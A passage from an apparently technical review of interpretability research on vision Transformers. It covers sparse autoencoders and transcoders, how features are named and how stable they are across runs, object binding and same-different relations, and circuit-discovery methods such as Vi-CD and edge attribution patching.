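The Prisma toolkit saves researchers much of this training. Joseph and colleagues released it with more than 80 pretrained SAEs, which cover every layer of the base-size CLIP and DINO models, and with transcoders for every layer of CLIP. Each SAE maps a 768-number activation to 49,152 features. CLIP has separate SAEs for the class token, the patch tokens and all tokens together.

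The CLIP SAEs needed many more active features than SAEs for language models. A good SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses between 12 and 74 features per token, whereas the standard SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 used about 500 or more per patch to explain a comparable share of the variance. Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may carry denser information than text, or that training methods borrowed from language may be badly suited to images. They also note that this CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens, so each patch represents a larger part of the input.

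But the number depends on more than the images. Fel and colleagues, in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2 that explained over 88% of the variance using only 8 features per token. They used a different model and made 50 passes over the data instead of one, so the two results don't establish how many properties a patch has.

A stricter limit on active features doesn't guarantee clearer features. Joseph and colleagues still found features with mixed meanings when they limited CLIP SAEs to 64 or 128 active features, and suggest that a higher limit may be necessary. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that a low limit forces the SAE to build composite features. If an image contains fur, grass and a fence but the SAE can use only two features, combining fur and grass into a single "fur on grass" feature gives a lower reconstruction error than leaving one property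 out. Researchers therefore need evidence other than sparsity that the features make sense.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the contents of an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder approximates that computation for one MLP. In the version that Ding and colleagues trained, with $x$ as the MLP's input,

$$z_{\text{TC}}(x) = \phi_k\left(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\,z_{\text{TC}}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

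$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$$

The function $\phi_k$ keeps the $k$ highest scores, as in a TopK SAE. However, a transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output for a given input vector, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the input vector itself.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. With SAEs, the original MLP lies between the features of two layers, and its response to a given change depends on the rest of its input. The effect of one SAE feature on another, measured on one image, may therefore not hold for the next. A transcoder replaces the MLP with features whose inputs and outputs are explicit. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. The dot product of an earlier feature's decoder vector with a later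 feature's encoder vector gives the earlier feature's direct influence on the later one's score, and it is the same for every image.

The simplification leaves out three things that depend on the image: attention may move the early feature's addition to another token, layer normalisation rescales it, and the later feature must still be among the top $k$ to activate. A transcoder may also reproduce an MLP's output through different steps. Ding and colleagues trained their transcoders on ImageNet photographs but used them to study icons, which look quite different, so the transcoders may match the MLPs well on the photographs but not on the icons. The researchers also kept 1,024 features active for each token, far more than a person could inspect.

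### Giving a feature a name

A trained SAE produces numbered directions, and researchers must work out what each one means, usually by displaying the images that activate a feature most strongly. This works poorly in early layers, where a feature may respond to a small patch that is hard to spot in a full photograph. The residual replacement study therefore displayed the top patches as well as the top images. It also listed the classes of the top images and the classes that the feature's direction supports when passed through the model's final classifier. These class lists help mainly in late layers.

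The researchers then tested whether people could make sense of the results. For each layer, they randomly sampled 640 visualisations, some of SAE features and some of the model's own neurons. Without knowing which was which, they rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). Because the researchers might recognise typical SAE features, 16 students with no training in mechanistic interpretability repeated the task. Both groups rated features significantly higher than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally lower in the middle layers, where features often stood for abstract properties such as the narrow space between two objects.

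This result is good evidence that SAE features show more recognisable patterns than neurons do. It doesn't show that a particular feature has been named correctly, because the raters judged whether they could see a pattern, not whether their explanation predicted the feature's response to new images. Top examples may also give an incomplete picture, since a feature that responds strongly to smiles might respond weakly to many other things. Zaigrajew and colleagues, following earlier work on language models, attribute weak activations to the SAE's need to reconstruct its input rather than to meaning.

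Human naming is also slow and subjective. For the residual replacement work, researchers annotated 200 features per layer across the three models, about 6,600 in total, and cross-checked one another's interpretations. A dictionary of 49,152 features per layer is too large to annotate this way.

For SAEs trained on CLIP's final vectors, Zaigrajew and colleagues automated the naming of features by comparing each feature's direction with CLIP's text vectors for a list of words. One feature's direction was closest to "smile", with a cosine similarity of 0.59 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and the images and captions that activated it most contained smiles. After validation, 140 features in that SAE had names. The smallest dictionary they trained has 4,096 features, so the great majority remained unnamed. As with TextSpan, the vocabulary limits what the method can find.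 According to the residual replacement study, CLIP itself may also fail to represent subtle visual properties, in which case a longer word list would not help.

Ding and colleagues instead asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model that can also process images, to list words for what was visible in a set of icons, and then to record which of those words applied to each icon. They named a transcoder feature after the words whose presence correlated most with its activation. People who checked the annotations found that, on average, 0.68 of the 10 words listed for an icon did not apply to it, compared with 8.36 when the lists were random. So the annotations were mostly accurate, but the last step of the naming method hides some of a feature's mistakes because it removes, for each icon, any name that the annotations don't confirm. A feature for both "red" and "circle" then gets the label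 "red" on a red square, which makes it look more specific than it is. If the same feature activated on a blue square, the method would discard both names without counting an error.

ViSAE, a toolbox presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides better images and vocabulary for naming features. *Inside the Visual Mind*, the paper that introduces it, argues that existing image sets give researchers too little control over which concepts they cover. The toolbox includes 64,000 probe images, which researchers run through a model to see which features respond, and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. The paper reports that the images cover concepts 20 times more efficiently than ImageNet and that the vocabulary improves interpretation accuracy by 28.7% over existing concept sets. A larger vocabulary leaves fewer features without a suitable name, but a feature that mixes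 several properties still has no single correct name.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

Naming features is worthwhile only if they reflect the model rather than an accident of training. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same SAE several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They matched the features of each pair of runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the matches:

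$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\Pi} \frac{1}{n}\,\text{Tr}\left(D^{\top}\Pi D'\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $\Pi$ is a way of pairing those in $D$ with those in $D'$. Two identical dictionaries score 1, whatever order their features are in. TopK SAEs for DINOv2 scored 0.54. For example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, and its best match there had a similarity of only 0.58. Fel and colleagues say that a score of about 0.5 means that roughly half of the features survive and half are new. The same average could also result if every feature changed moderately.

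An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including places where the model never produces an activation. The Archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to 1. Geometrically, this keeps the dictionary inside the data's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every data point. There are too many activations to average directly, so Fel and colleagues first summarised them by 32,000 cluster centres $C$. In the version that worked best overall, the dictionary is

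$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda\|_2^2 \leq \delta$$

where each row of $W$ contains the averaging weights and $\Lambda$ allows a small departure from the hull. On DINOv2, this relaxed version raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93, while the share of variance explained barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%.

Part of the agreement may come from how the method is initialised. In the published pseudocode, every feature begins at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the same centres begin with the same dictionary. A stable dictionary isn't necessarily correct. Older factorisation methods scored about as high on stability but explained only 55% to 67% of the variance.

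Fel and colleagues therefore ran tests with known answers. They made collages of four objects each, such as different gems, and gave the SAE as many features as there were kinds of object. They measured how accurately each object's best single feature indicated its presence. On DINOv2 activations, accuracy rose from 81% with TopK to 94% with the relaxed Archetypal SAE. They also compared the dictionary's directions with the class directions in a supervised ViT's final layer. With 32,000 features, the average best match was 0.29 for TopK and up to 0.50 for the relaxed version. The constraint seems to recover more of the directions the model uses, though many class directions still had no close match.

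Features can also interfere when they are active together. If one feature pushes the reconstruction in one direction and another pushes it back, a researcher reading the code would see two properties where the activation may contain neither. Fel and colleagues measured much less of this cancellation in the relaxed Archetypal SAE (0.012) than in TopK (135.7). However, some directions in the new dictionary were almost parallel, with a highest overlap of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. Such directions conflict with the hypothesis that features are nearly perpendicular.

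### Broad and narrow features

The pressure to use few features can also distort the relationship between general and specific ones. Suppose a dictionary contains "animal" and "dog". Describing a dog correctly takes both, but if the SAE adds the "animal" direction to its "dog" feature, it needs only one. The "animal" feature then activates for cats and horses but not for dogs, so its name becomes misleading. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it on artificial data with 20 known features arranged in a hierarchy. In a standard SAE with 20 features, the general features did not activate when their specific ones were active.

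Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are named after Russian nesting dolls. During training, the first few features in the dictionary must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so must several longer sections that begin with the same features. The earliest features therefore have to remain useful without the later, more specific ones.

Zaigrajew and colleagues developed a Matryoshka SAE for CLIP independently, to solve a different problem. Older SAEs use no fixed $k$ and instead penalise the sum of all feature strengths, which makes the SAE underestimate them. TopK avoids this but uses the same number of features for a blank wall as for a crowded market. Their version applies TopK several times to the same scores, with $k$ equal to successive powers of 2, and adds up the errors:

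$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\,\|x - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2, \qquad k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_h$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ uses the $k_i$ strongest features, and $\alpha_i$ weights its error. After training, a user can choose any $k$ or leave the number of features unfixed. To test how well the features preserve useful information, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran a linear classifier on CLIP's original vectors and on the reconstructions, and recorded how often it chose the same ImageNet class for both.

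| SAE for CLIP | Variance unexplained | Same class chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on feature strength | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small k | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.2% | 99.5% |

When the number of active features is not fixed, the Matryoshka version that favours small $k$ has a slight advantage over TopK with 256 active features, but it activates about four times as many (17% of its 6,144 features, or about 1,050). A fairer comparison used Matryoshka SAEs trained only with $k$ = 128 and $k$ = 256. These were about as sparse as the TopK version with 128 active features and reconstructed about as well as the better of the two TopK versions.

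This design may not prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues require the same early features to work alone for every input, whereas in the CLIP version the strongest features can differ for each image, so "animal" need not stay active when "dog" is stronger. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention absorption as one possible reason their features are not perfectly perpendicular.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

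Every SAE discards part of the activation, and the size of the discarded part doesn't show how much it matters. A small component that separates two breeds of dog may matter more to the model's answer than a large one that tracks brightness. The direct test is to replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how the model's performance changes.

Joseph and colleagues found that using the SAE's reconstruction in some layers of CLIP and DINO improved performance. They suggest that the SAE may remove noise, but they don't know the exact mechanism. The improvement doesn't settle the objection, because an SAE is supposed to explain the original model. If the reconstruction changes the model's behaviour, even for the better, the features describe something other than the model's normal computation.

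Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a partial answer for language models. They limit how poorly the original model can perform on new text, using only measurements that involve its SAE:

$$R(M) \leq R(h_{G^{\star}}) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. $R(h_{G^{\star}})$ is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions built from a pool of features that appeared in a sample of text. The term $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the probability that new text needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible loss values.

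The limit was informative for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B only in that it was lower than the loss of a model that guesses every token with equal probability. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave much tighter limits than early and middle ones, partly because the computation that followed amplified their errors less. GPT-2 Small showed little difference between layers. Researchers working on image models would therefore need to measure the effect of reconstruction errors in each layer separately. Even a tight limit would not show whether the features' names are correct, a question Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside.

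### Are visual concepts directions at all?

A more basic objection is that better training might not help if image models don't represent concepts as separate directions. Fel and colleagues raise this doubt in *Into the Rabbit Hull* after using the linear hypothesis to build their 32,000-feature dictionary for DINOv2. Consistent with the hypothesis, features were spread over many neurons, and some formed opposite pairs, with one direction for each end of the same scale. But the directions were more clustered than the hypothesis predicts. The tokens of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position. If each token combined a few independent features, neighbouring tokens would be more likely to differ abruptly as features switched on and off.

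They propose instead that a token is a sum of several mixtures. A brown rabbit's token might lie near "rabbit" in a region of animals, near "brown" in a region of colours and near "fluffy" in a region of textures. In symbols,

$$x = \sum_{m}\sum_{j} \lambda_{m,j}\,v_{m,j}, \qquad \lambda_{m,j} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j}\lambda_{m,j} = 1 \text{ for each } m$$

where $m$ runs over the regions and the vectors $v_{m,j}$ are landmarks, or archetypes, within them. Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the geometric operation of adding regions together. Attention makes it plausible, because a head's attention weights meet the same two conditions, and the model adds the heads' outputs.

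The two hypotheses make different predictions about increasing a feature's strength. If "rabbit" is a direction, moving further along it always strengthens the feature. If it is a landmark in a bounded region, moving past it leads to activations that the model never produces, and the result may no longer mean anything.

Some of the clustering in the dictionary may come from the archetypal constraint that Fel and colleagues used to build it. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the relaxed version of that constraint produced more strongly overlapping directions than an ordinary TopK SAE did. The smooth token clouds are stronger evidence than the dictionary, because researchers can observe them directly in the model's activations. The argument from attention covers only part of the network, since MLPs also write to the residual stream and their outputs need not be weighted averages of a few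 landmarks.

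## What does a vision Transformer represent at each depth?

Sparse autoencoders yield enough readable features to compare one layer with the next, even if image models don't store every concept as a direction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* makes this comparison by sorting 6,600 annotated features by hand. The features come from a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and the eleven categories include line, colour, texture, object and position. An "object" feature responds to a concrete thing or part, such as a dog's nose. A "semantic" feature responds to a consistent idea that a single word may not describe. Other categories cover features that mix several patterns and features in which the annotators found no pattern.

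### From colours to objects

In the supervised ViT, features for simple properties such as colour and line appear mostly in early layers, while features for objects and their parts become more common with depth. One feature in layer 5, counting from zero, responds to the foreheads of many different animals. CLIP and DINOv2 show a similar progression.

Early features also depend on how the model divides the image into patches. One feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners that fit well inside a single patch, but doesn't respond to the same corners when they cross a patch boundary. At this depth, tokens have had little chance to exchange information through attention, so each mainly describes its own patch. A convolutional filter would detect the corner in either position because it slides across the whole image.

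Raters had found the middle layers hardest to interpret. These layers tended to contain two distinct groups of features, one that activated often and strongly and another that activated rarely and weakly.

The low ratings could mean that the model represents things people have no words for, or that the autoencoders work less well in these layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It compared rarely activating features from the pretrained Prisma autoencoders for CLIP with those from autoencoders with random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random versions was not always sharp. The blind ratings in the larger survey compared features only with neurons, so they don't rule out this problem.

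The progression from colours to objects is broad enough that it would hold even if a fair number of the labels were wrong. But people assigned those labels by looking at examples, and sorting a feature into a category doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Curves and positions

The researchers measured two kinds of feature more systematically. To study curve detectors, they generated images with a curve in every patch, varying the angle and curvature. For each angle, they recorded each feature's highest activation over all patches and images. The curve detectors in the supervised ViT's second layer each responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles. Researchers had already found this arrangement in convolutional networks such as InceptionV1. Finding it in a ViT too supports the speculation by Olah and colleagues that similar features form in different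 models, since a ViT has no sliding filters that would favour curve detection.

This test controls the input better than a collection of top-activating photographs. However, all the test images showed curves, so a detector that also responded to something else would have produced the same result. The researchers also recorded only the highest activation, so the test doesn't show how a detector responds to a typical curve at its preferred angle.

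To find position detectors, they calculated how much a feature's activity reveals about where a patch lies in the image:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{\bar f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-\bar f}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $f_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $\bar f$ is its average over all positions. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 0. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a feature that is always active in the top row and never elsewhere scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted features above 0.05 as position detectors. This threshold excludes features that are active at only one patch, because they can score at most about 0.03.

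Position detectors in early layers of the supervised ViT tend to respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, they respond to more diffuse regions, probably because attention mixes information from different places. Together, the detectors still cover the whole image.

### Comparing two objects

Features for individual objects don't show whether a model can relate one object to another. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained ViTs to judge one such relation, whether objects are the same. In the simpler task, each image shows two small objects on a white background, drawn from 16 shapes and 16 colours. The correct answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. The shade varies from pixel to pixel, so a model can't solve the task by comparing single pixels.

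In the harder task, each image shows two pairs of objects. The model has to classify each pair as matching or not, and then compare the two results, so an image with two mismatched pairs counts as "same". After training on 6,400 images per task, CLIP and DINOv2 scored at least 98% on new images in both tasks.

Lepori and colleagues then measured how much attention each head directed from an object's patches to anything outside that object, averaged over 1,000 images. In CLIP ViT-B/16, heads in the first six layers mostly connected patches of the same object. In the simpler task, attention from one object to the other peaked in layer 6. In the harder task, attention within each pair peaked in layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaked later. They called the earlier layers the perceptual stage and the later layers the relational stage.

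Because attention weights don't show what information a head moves, Lepori and colleagues also intervened on the residual stream. For an image of an orange cross and a brown cross, the correct answer is "different". Copying only the colour "brown" from an object in another image into the model's representation of the orange cross should change the answer to "same". They chose a second image whose correct answer was also "different", so accidentally copying that image's answer could not produce the change.

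To find the part of the vector that carries colour, they used distributed alignment search:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\left[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

The matrix $R$ rotates the vectors from the original image ($h_{\text{base}}$) and from the other image ($h_{\text{source}}$). The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each rotated dimension to replace and a 0 for each one to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts $R$ and $m$ until the replacement has the intended effect, and the researchers then test them on new images.

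In CLIP's early layers, Lepori and colleagues could replace colour information without disturbing shape information, and vice versa. From layer 5 onwards, the replacements did no better than chance, which suggests that the model had already used the information about individual objects. A flexible search like this can find a way to change the answer that the model doesn't normally use. As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the second image, which changed the answers no more often than chance.

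They next gave both objects an artificial property vector to test whether the comparison works only for familiar colours and shapes. The comparison worked best when this vector was the sum of two real ones, worked less well when it was their average, and failed when it was random. The comparison is therefore more general than a memorised list of objects, but it doesn't work on arbitrary content.

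In the harder task, a linear probe could decode from layer 5 onward whether a pair matched. When Lepori and colleagues added the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair's representation in layer 5, the model reliably treated the pair as mismatched. The same change had much less effect in later layers, so the probe alone would have been misleading about where the model uses this information.

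Lepori and colleagues also trained ViTs from scratch on images with a limited set of shape and colour combinations. These models performed at chance on the harder task (50.1% accuracy). One addition to the training objective encouraged separate representations of colour and shape, and another encouraged the staged pattern of attention. Accuracy reached only 54.4% with the first alone and stayed at 50.1% with the second alone, but rose to 94.1% with both.

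The two stages can therefore help a model learn the task, but they are not necessary. A masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, did not show the two stages but still scored 93.4% on the harder task after fine-tuning. The stages also do not guarantee that a model can apply what it has learned. On photorealistic images of the simpler task, DINOv2 had a similar two-stage pattern but scored 48.0%, about chance, while CLIP scored 93.9%.

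*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) suggests that comparing relations involves competing mechanisms. It used a version of the two-pair task with vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. It identified one circuit that matches objects by their surface features and another that matches the abstract relation. Interventions in three model families traced both circuits to a few attention heads in late layers. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they could reach the relational answer without those heads.

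### Which patches belong together?

In the same-different tasks, each object occupied a fixed group of patches on an empty background. In a photograph, a model has to work out which patches belong to the same object, a process called object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide whether two patches, with vectors $x$ and $y$, come from the same object:

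$$s(x, y) = \sigma\left(x^{\top} W y + b\right)$$

The learned matrix $W$ and number $b$ produce a score, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two vectors matters because whether two patches belong together depends on how they compare. Suppose each patch carries +1 if it belongs to one dog and −1 if it belongs to another. The product is +1 for patches from the same dog and −1 for patches from different dogs. The sum is 2 or −2 for the same dog and 0 for different dogs, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases.

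On scenes from ADE20K, the probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, compared with 77.2% for a threshold on the distance between the two vectors and 72.6% for answering "different" for every pair. The probe also outperformed probes that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes. The vectors must therefore contain some information about individual objects as well as their types.

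Li and colleagues followed this information through the layers using a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In middle layers, it distinguished the individual objects, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together.

Position may explain the change. If identical patches from two different cars had the same position vector, attention would give them identical outputs, and the model could not tell which car each belonged to. Li and colleagues found that patch coordinates became noticeably harder to decode around layer 21 of 24. They suggest that the model uses position to separate objects and later discards it to make room for information about meaning. The increasingly diffuse position detectors in the supervised ViT fit this account, although the evidence for this order comes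 mainly from a few constructed images.

To test whether the model uses the binding information, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each layer-18 vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the image's patches. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline objects from the model's output. Its score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines.

| Change in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large | Outlines by class | Outlines of individual objects | DINO training loss |
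|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Shuffle half of the patches | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| Shuffle all patches | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |
| Give every patch its object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

The larger drop for individual objects fits with the shuffled part carrying binding information. The improvement in the last row does too, since the researchers used the true outlines to calculate each object's average. But shuffling any similarly sized part of the vector might reduce performance somewhat, so comparing this result with the effect of shuffling a part unrelated to objects would strengthen the evidence. The probe's scores also correlated only modestly with attention in the next layer (0.16 and 0.20 in the two middle layers reported). Li and colleagues state that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

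The 90.2% accuracy also hides large differences between pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe becomes less likely to link two patches of the same object as the distance $d$ between them grows:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The first term fades with distance at a rate set by $\lambda$, and $c$ is the level that remains at large distances. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability for objects of 64 patches or more fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 apart to 0.50 for patches more than 22 apart. The curves for smaller objects were similar, so distance matters more than object size. The exact range is uncertain, because the drop between near and far patches varied from 0.19 to 0.44 with the type of probe.

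Some decline is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. A more informative result is that the probe was 12 to 13 points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance and object size, and it was about twice as large as the gap for a simple measure of vector similarity. Singal concludes that the signal combines local continuity with a weaker tendency to group patches by class. Singal used only probes and did not intervene on the model to test whether it relies on this signal.

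### What the training signal changes

Models trained with labels, with captions or by self-supervision all progress broadly from representing simple properties to representing objects. In the feature survey, the important features for two images of the same class also overlapped more in later layers of all three models, while the overlap between different classes stayed low. The models differ most clearly in how they represent relations between patches and between objects.

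| Model | Training images | Same-object probe, points above baseline | Accuracy on two-pair task | Two stages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 17.6 | 98.2% | Yes |
| CLIP | 400 million | 10.3 | 98.3% | Yes |
| Supervised ViT | 14.2 million | 11.6 | 89.3% | Loosely |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 3.7 | 93.4% | No |
| DINO | 1.28 million | not tested | 87.7% | No |

The probe results come from large models that Li and colleagues left unchanged, while the other columns describe the smaller models that Lepori and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning may explain why MAE did well on the two-pair task despite its weak binding signal. The objects in that task were also easy to separate from the background, so the task required little of the grouping that the probe measures.

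In DINOv2-Large, the same-object signal emerges in the middle layers and peaks about three-quarters of the way through the network. In CLIP and the supervised model, the signal stays fairly constant across layers, so their highest-scoring layers don't mark a distinct stage of processing.

Li and colleagues attribute the differences in binding to the training objective. DINOv2 is trained to give consistent outputs for different views of the same image, which may reward it for tracking objects. Captions and class labels also name objects, but may reward tracking them less directly. Lepori and colleagues instead suspect that the amount of training data explains the two stages, because the models trained on the most data showed them most clearly.

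Data alone can't explain the binding results, since CLIP was trained on far more images than DINOv2 but had a weaker binding signal. The evidence that the training objective explains them is also incomplete, because the models differ in both objective and data, and some of the rankings are unstable. When Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned on only 32 combinations of shape and colour, DINO beat MAE on the two-pair task by 94.7% to 85.3%, reversing their order in the table. Training the same ViT on the same images with each objective would separate the two explanations.

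## Can the path from image patches to a label be traced?

Circuit discovery is the search for the connections that a model's prediction depends on. Knowing which features appear at each depth isn't enough to identify these connections. A ViT may detect green in an early layer and round shapes in a middle one, and use both, one or neither to recognise an apple. In image models, researchers have built circuits from the model's own heads and MLPs, and from the features that sparse autoencoders and transcoders extract.

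### Pruning connections between heads and MLPs

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), a pruning method adapted from language models. The method treats a ViT as a graph whose nodes are the image input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the class scores. Every component adds to the residual stream and every later component reads from it, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. Removing an edge cuts one of a component's connections and leaves the others intact.

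The number of possible edges grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. Vi-CD reduces the number of edges by giving each layer a single attention-input node shared by all its heads, though the heads still send their outputs separately. In a ViT-Base model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, this lowers the count from 11,611 to 2,041. The drawback is that a circuit can show that information reached the attention block in layer 7, for example, but not which of the layer's heads used it.

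Activation patching also needs a corrupted input, and images have no simple equivalent of replacing the word "Colosseum" with "Louvre". Żukowska and colleagues used a dataset in which software had cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs and an image-generating model had filled the gap. The dataset pairs a photograph of a zebra on grassland, for example, with a version that shows only the grassland. For each class, they used 128 images that the model classified correctly.

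To test a candidate circuit $E_C$, Vi-CD mixes the two runs. Each component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u}\left[\,i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\,\right]$$

where $u$ runs over the earlier components, $r_u(x)$ is what $u$ contributes for the original image, and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is what it contributes for the corrupted one. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. Components have to recompute their outputs when their inputs change, since otherwise an edge early in the network could never affect the label.

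The search is greedy. It removes one edge and measures how much the target class's logit (its raw score) changes. If the loss is below a threshold, the edge stays out and the search moves on to the next edge in the smaller circuit.

In a made-up example, heads A and B both detect stripes. Each sends 1 to MLP C if the photograph shows a zebra and 0 if it doesn't. C adds its inputs and multiplies the sum by 6, but its output cannot exceed 6. The score for "zebra" is C's output plus 0.2 directly from head A. A photograph of a zebra therefore scores 6.2, which is above the threshold of 0.5.

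| Edge tested | Score before | Score without the edge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to score | 6.2 | 0.2 | Keep |
| A to score | 6.2 | 6 | Remove |
| A to C | 6 | 6 | Remove |
| B to C | 6 | 0 | Keep |

The remaining circuit runs from B through C to the score and preserves 6 of the 6.2 points, or 97%. But if the search had tested "B to C" before "A to C", it would have kept head A instead of B. Each circuit is enough to produce the label but is only part of the mechanism.

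Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs less computation than testing edges one by one. It estimates an edge's importance by multiplying the difference in its signal between the two runs by a gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a very small change in that signal. In the example, the combined input from A and B is well above the level at which C reaches its ceiling, so a very small drop in either signal doesn't affect the score. EAP therefore gives both edges an importance of zero and may discard both, although C needs at least one of them. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and original inputs. As A and B rise together from 0 to 1, C responds during the first half and stays at its ceiling during the second. EAP-IG therefore gives each edge an importance of 3 and discards neither.

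On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits had near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. They were about ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of comparable accuracy, while plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Using 3, 5 or 10 points for EAP-IG made little difference. Results on OpenCLIP followed the same pattern. Vi-CD takes more computation, however, because it has to patch every edge at least once. Żukowska and colleagues have not yet applied it to the largest models.

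The accuracy figures don't show whether a circuit can distinguish between classes, because each test uses only images of the target class. A circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would score 100% on the zebra test. Other results suggest that the circuits are more selective than that. When Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two classes, the combined circuit could distinguish the classes without more training. Circuits for similar classes also shared more edges. For example, the circuit for Pembroke corgis resembled the one for Cardigan corgis much more than the one for revolvers, and the revolver circuit most resembled those for rifles.

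The corrupted images also affect what the circuit can contain. Since the grassland is the same in both images, edges that carry only background information show almost no difference between the runs, and Vi-CD can remove them without making the circuit appear less faithful. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs the search to the object. However, background information still reaches the model through edges outside the circuit. If a model recognises waterbirds partly by the water, a Vi-CD circuit for waterbirds will omit that part of the explanation and may still appear faithful.

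### Linking features across layers

A Vi-CD circuit identifies components but not what they send each other. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead builds circuits from the SAE features that its researchers had annotated. Each node is a feature in one layer's residual stream, or the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Edges connect nodes in adjacent layers. The importance of the edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

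$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the target class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose that "round" has an activation of 3 and a median of 1, that each unit of "round" adds 0.5 to "apple", and that each unit of "apple" adds 2 to $m$. The importance of the edge is then 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. This is attribution patching, the same approximation that EAP uses, so it can fail for the same reason when a component has reached its ceiling.

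To find a circuit, the method keeps the $k$ features in the last layer that matter most for the class. In the layer before, it keeps the $k$ features that matter most to those already chosen, and it repeats this step back to the first layer. Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its effect on all later features, including ones left out of the circuit.

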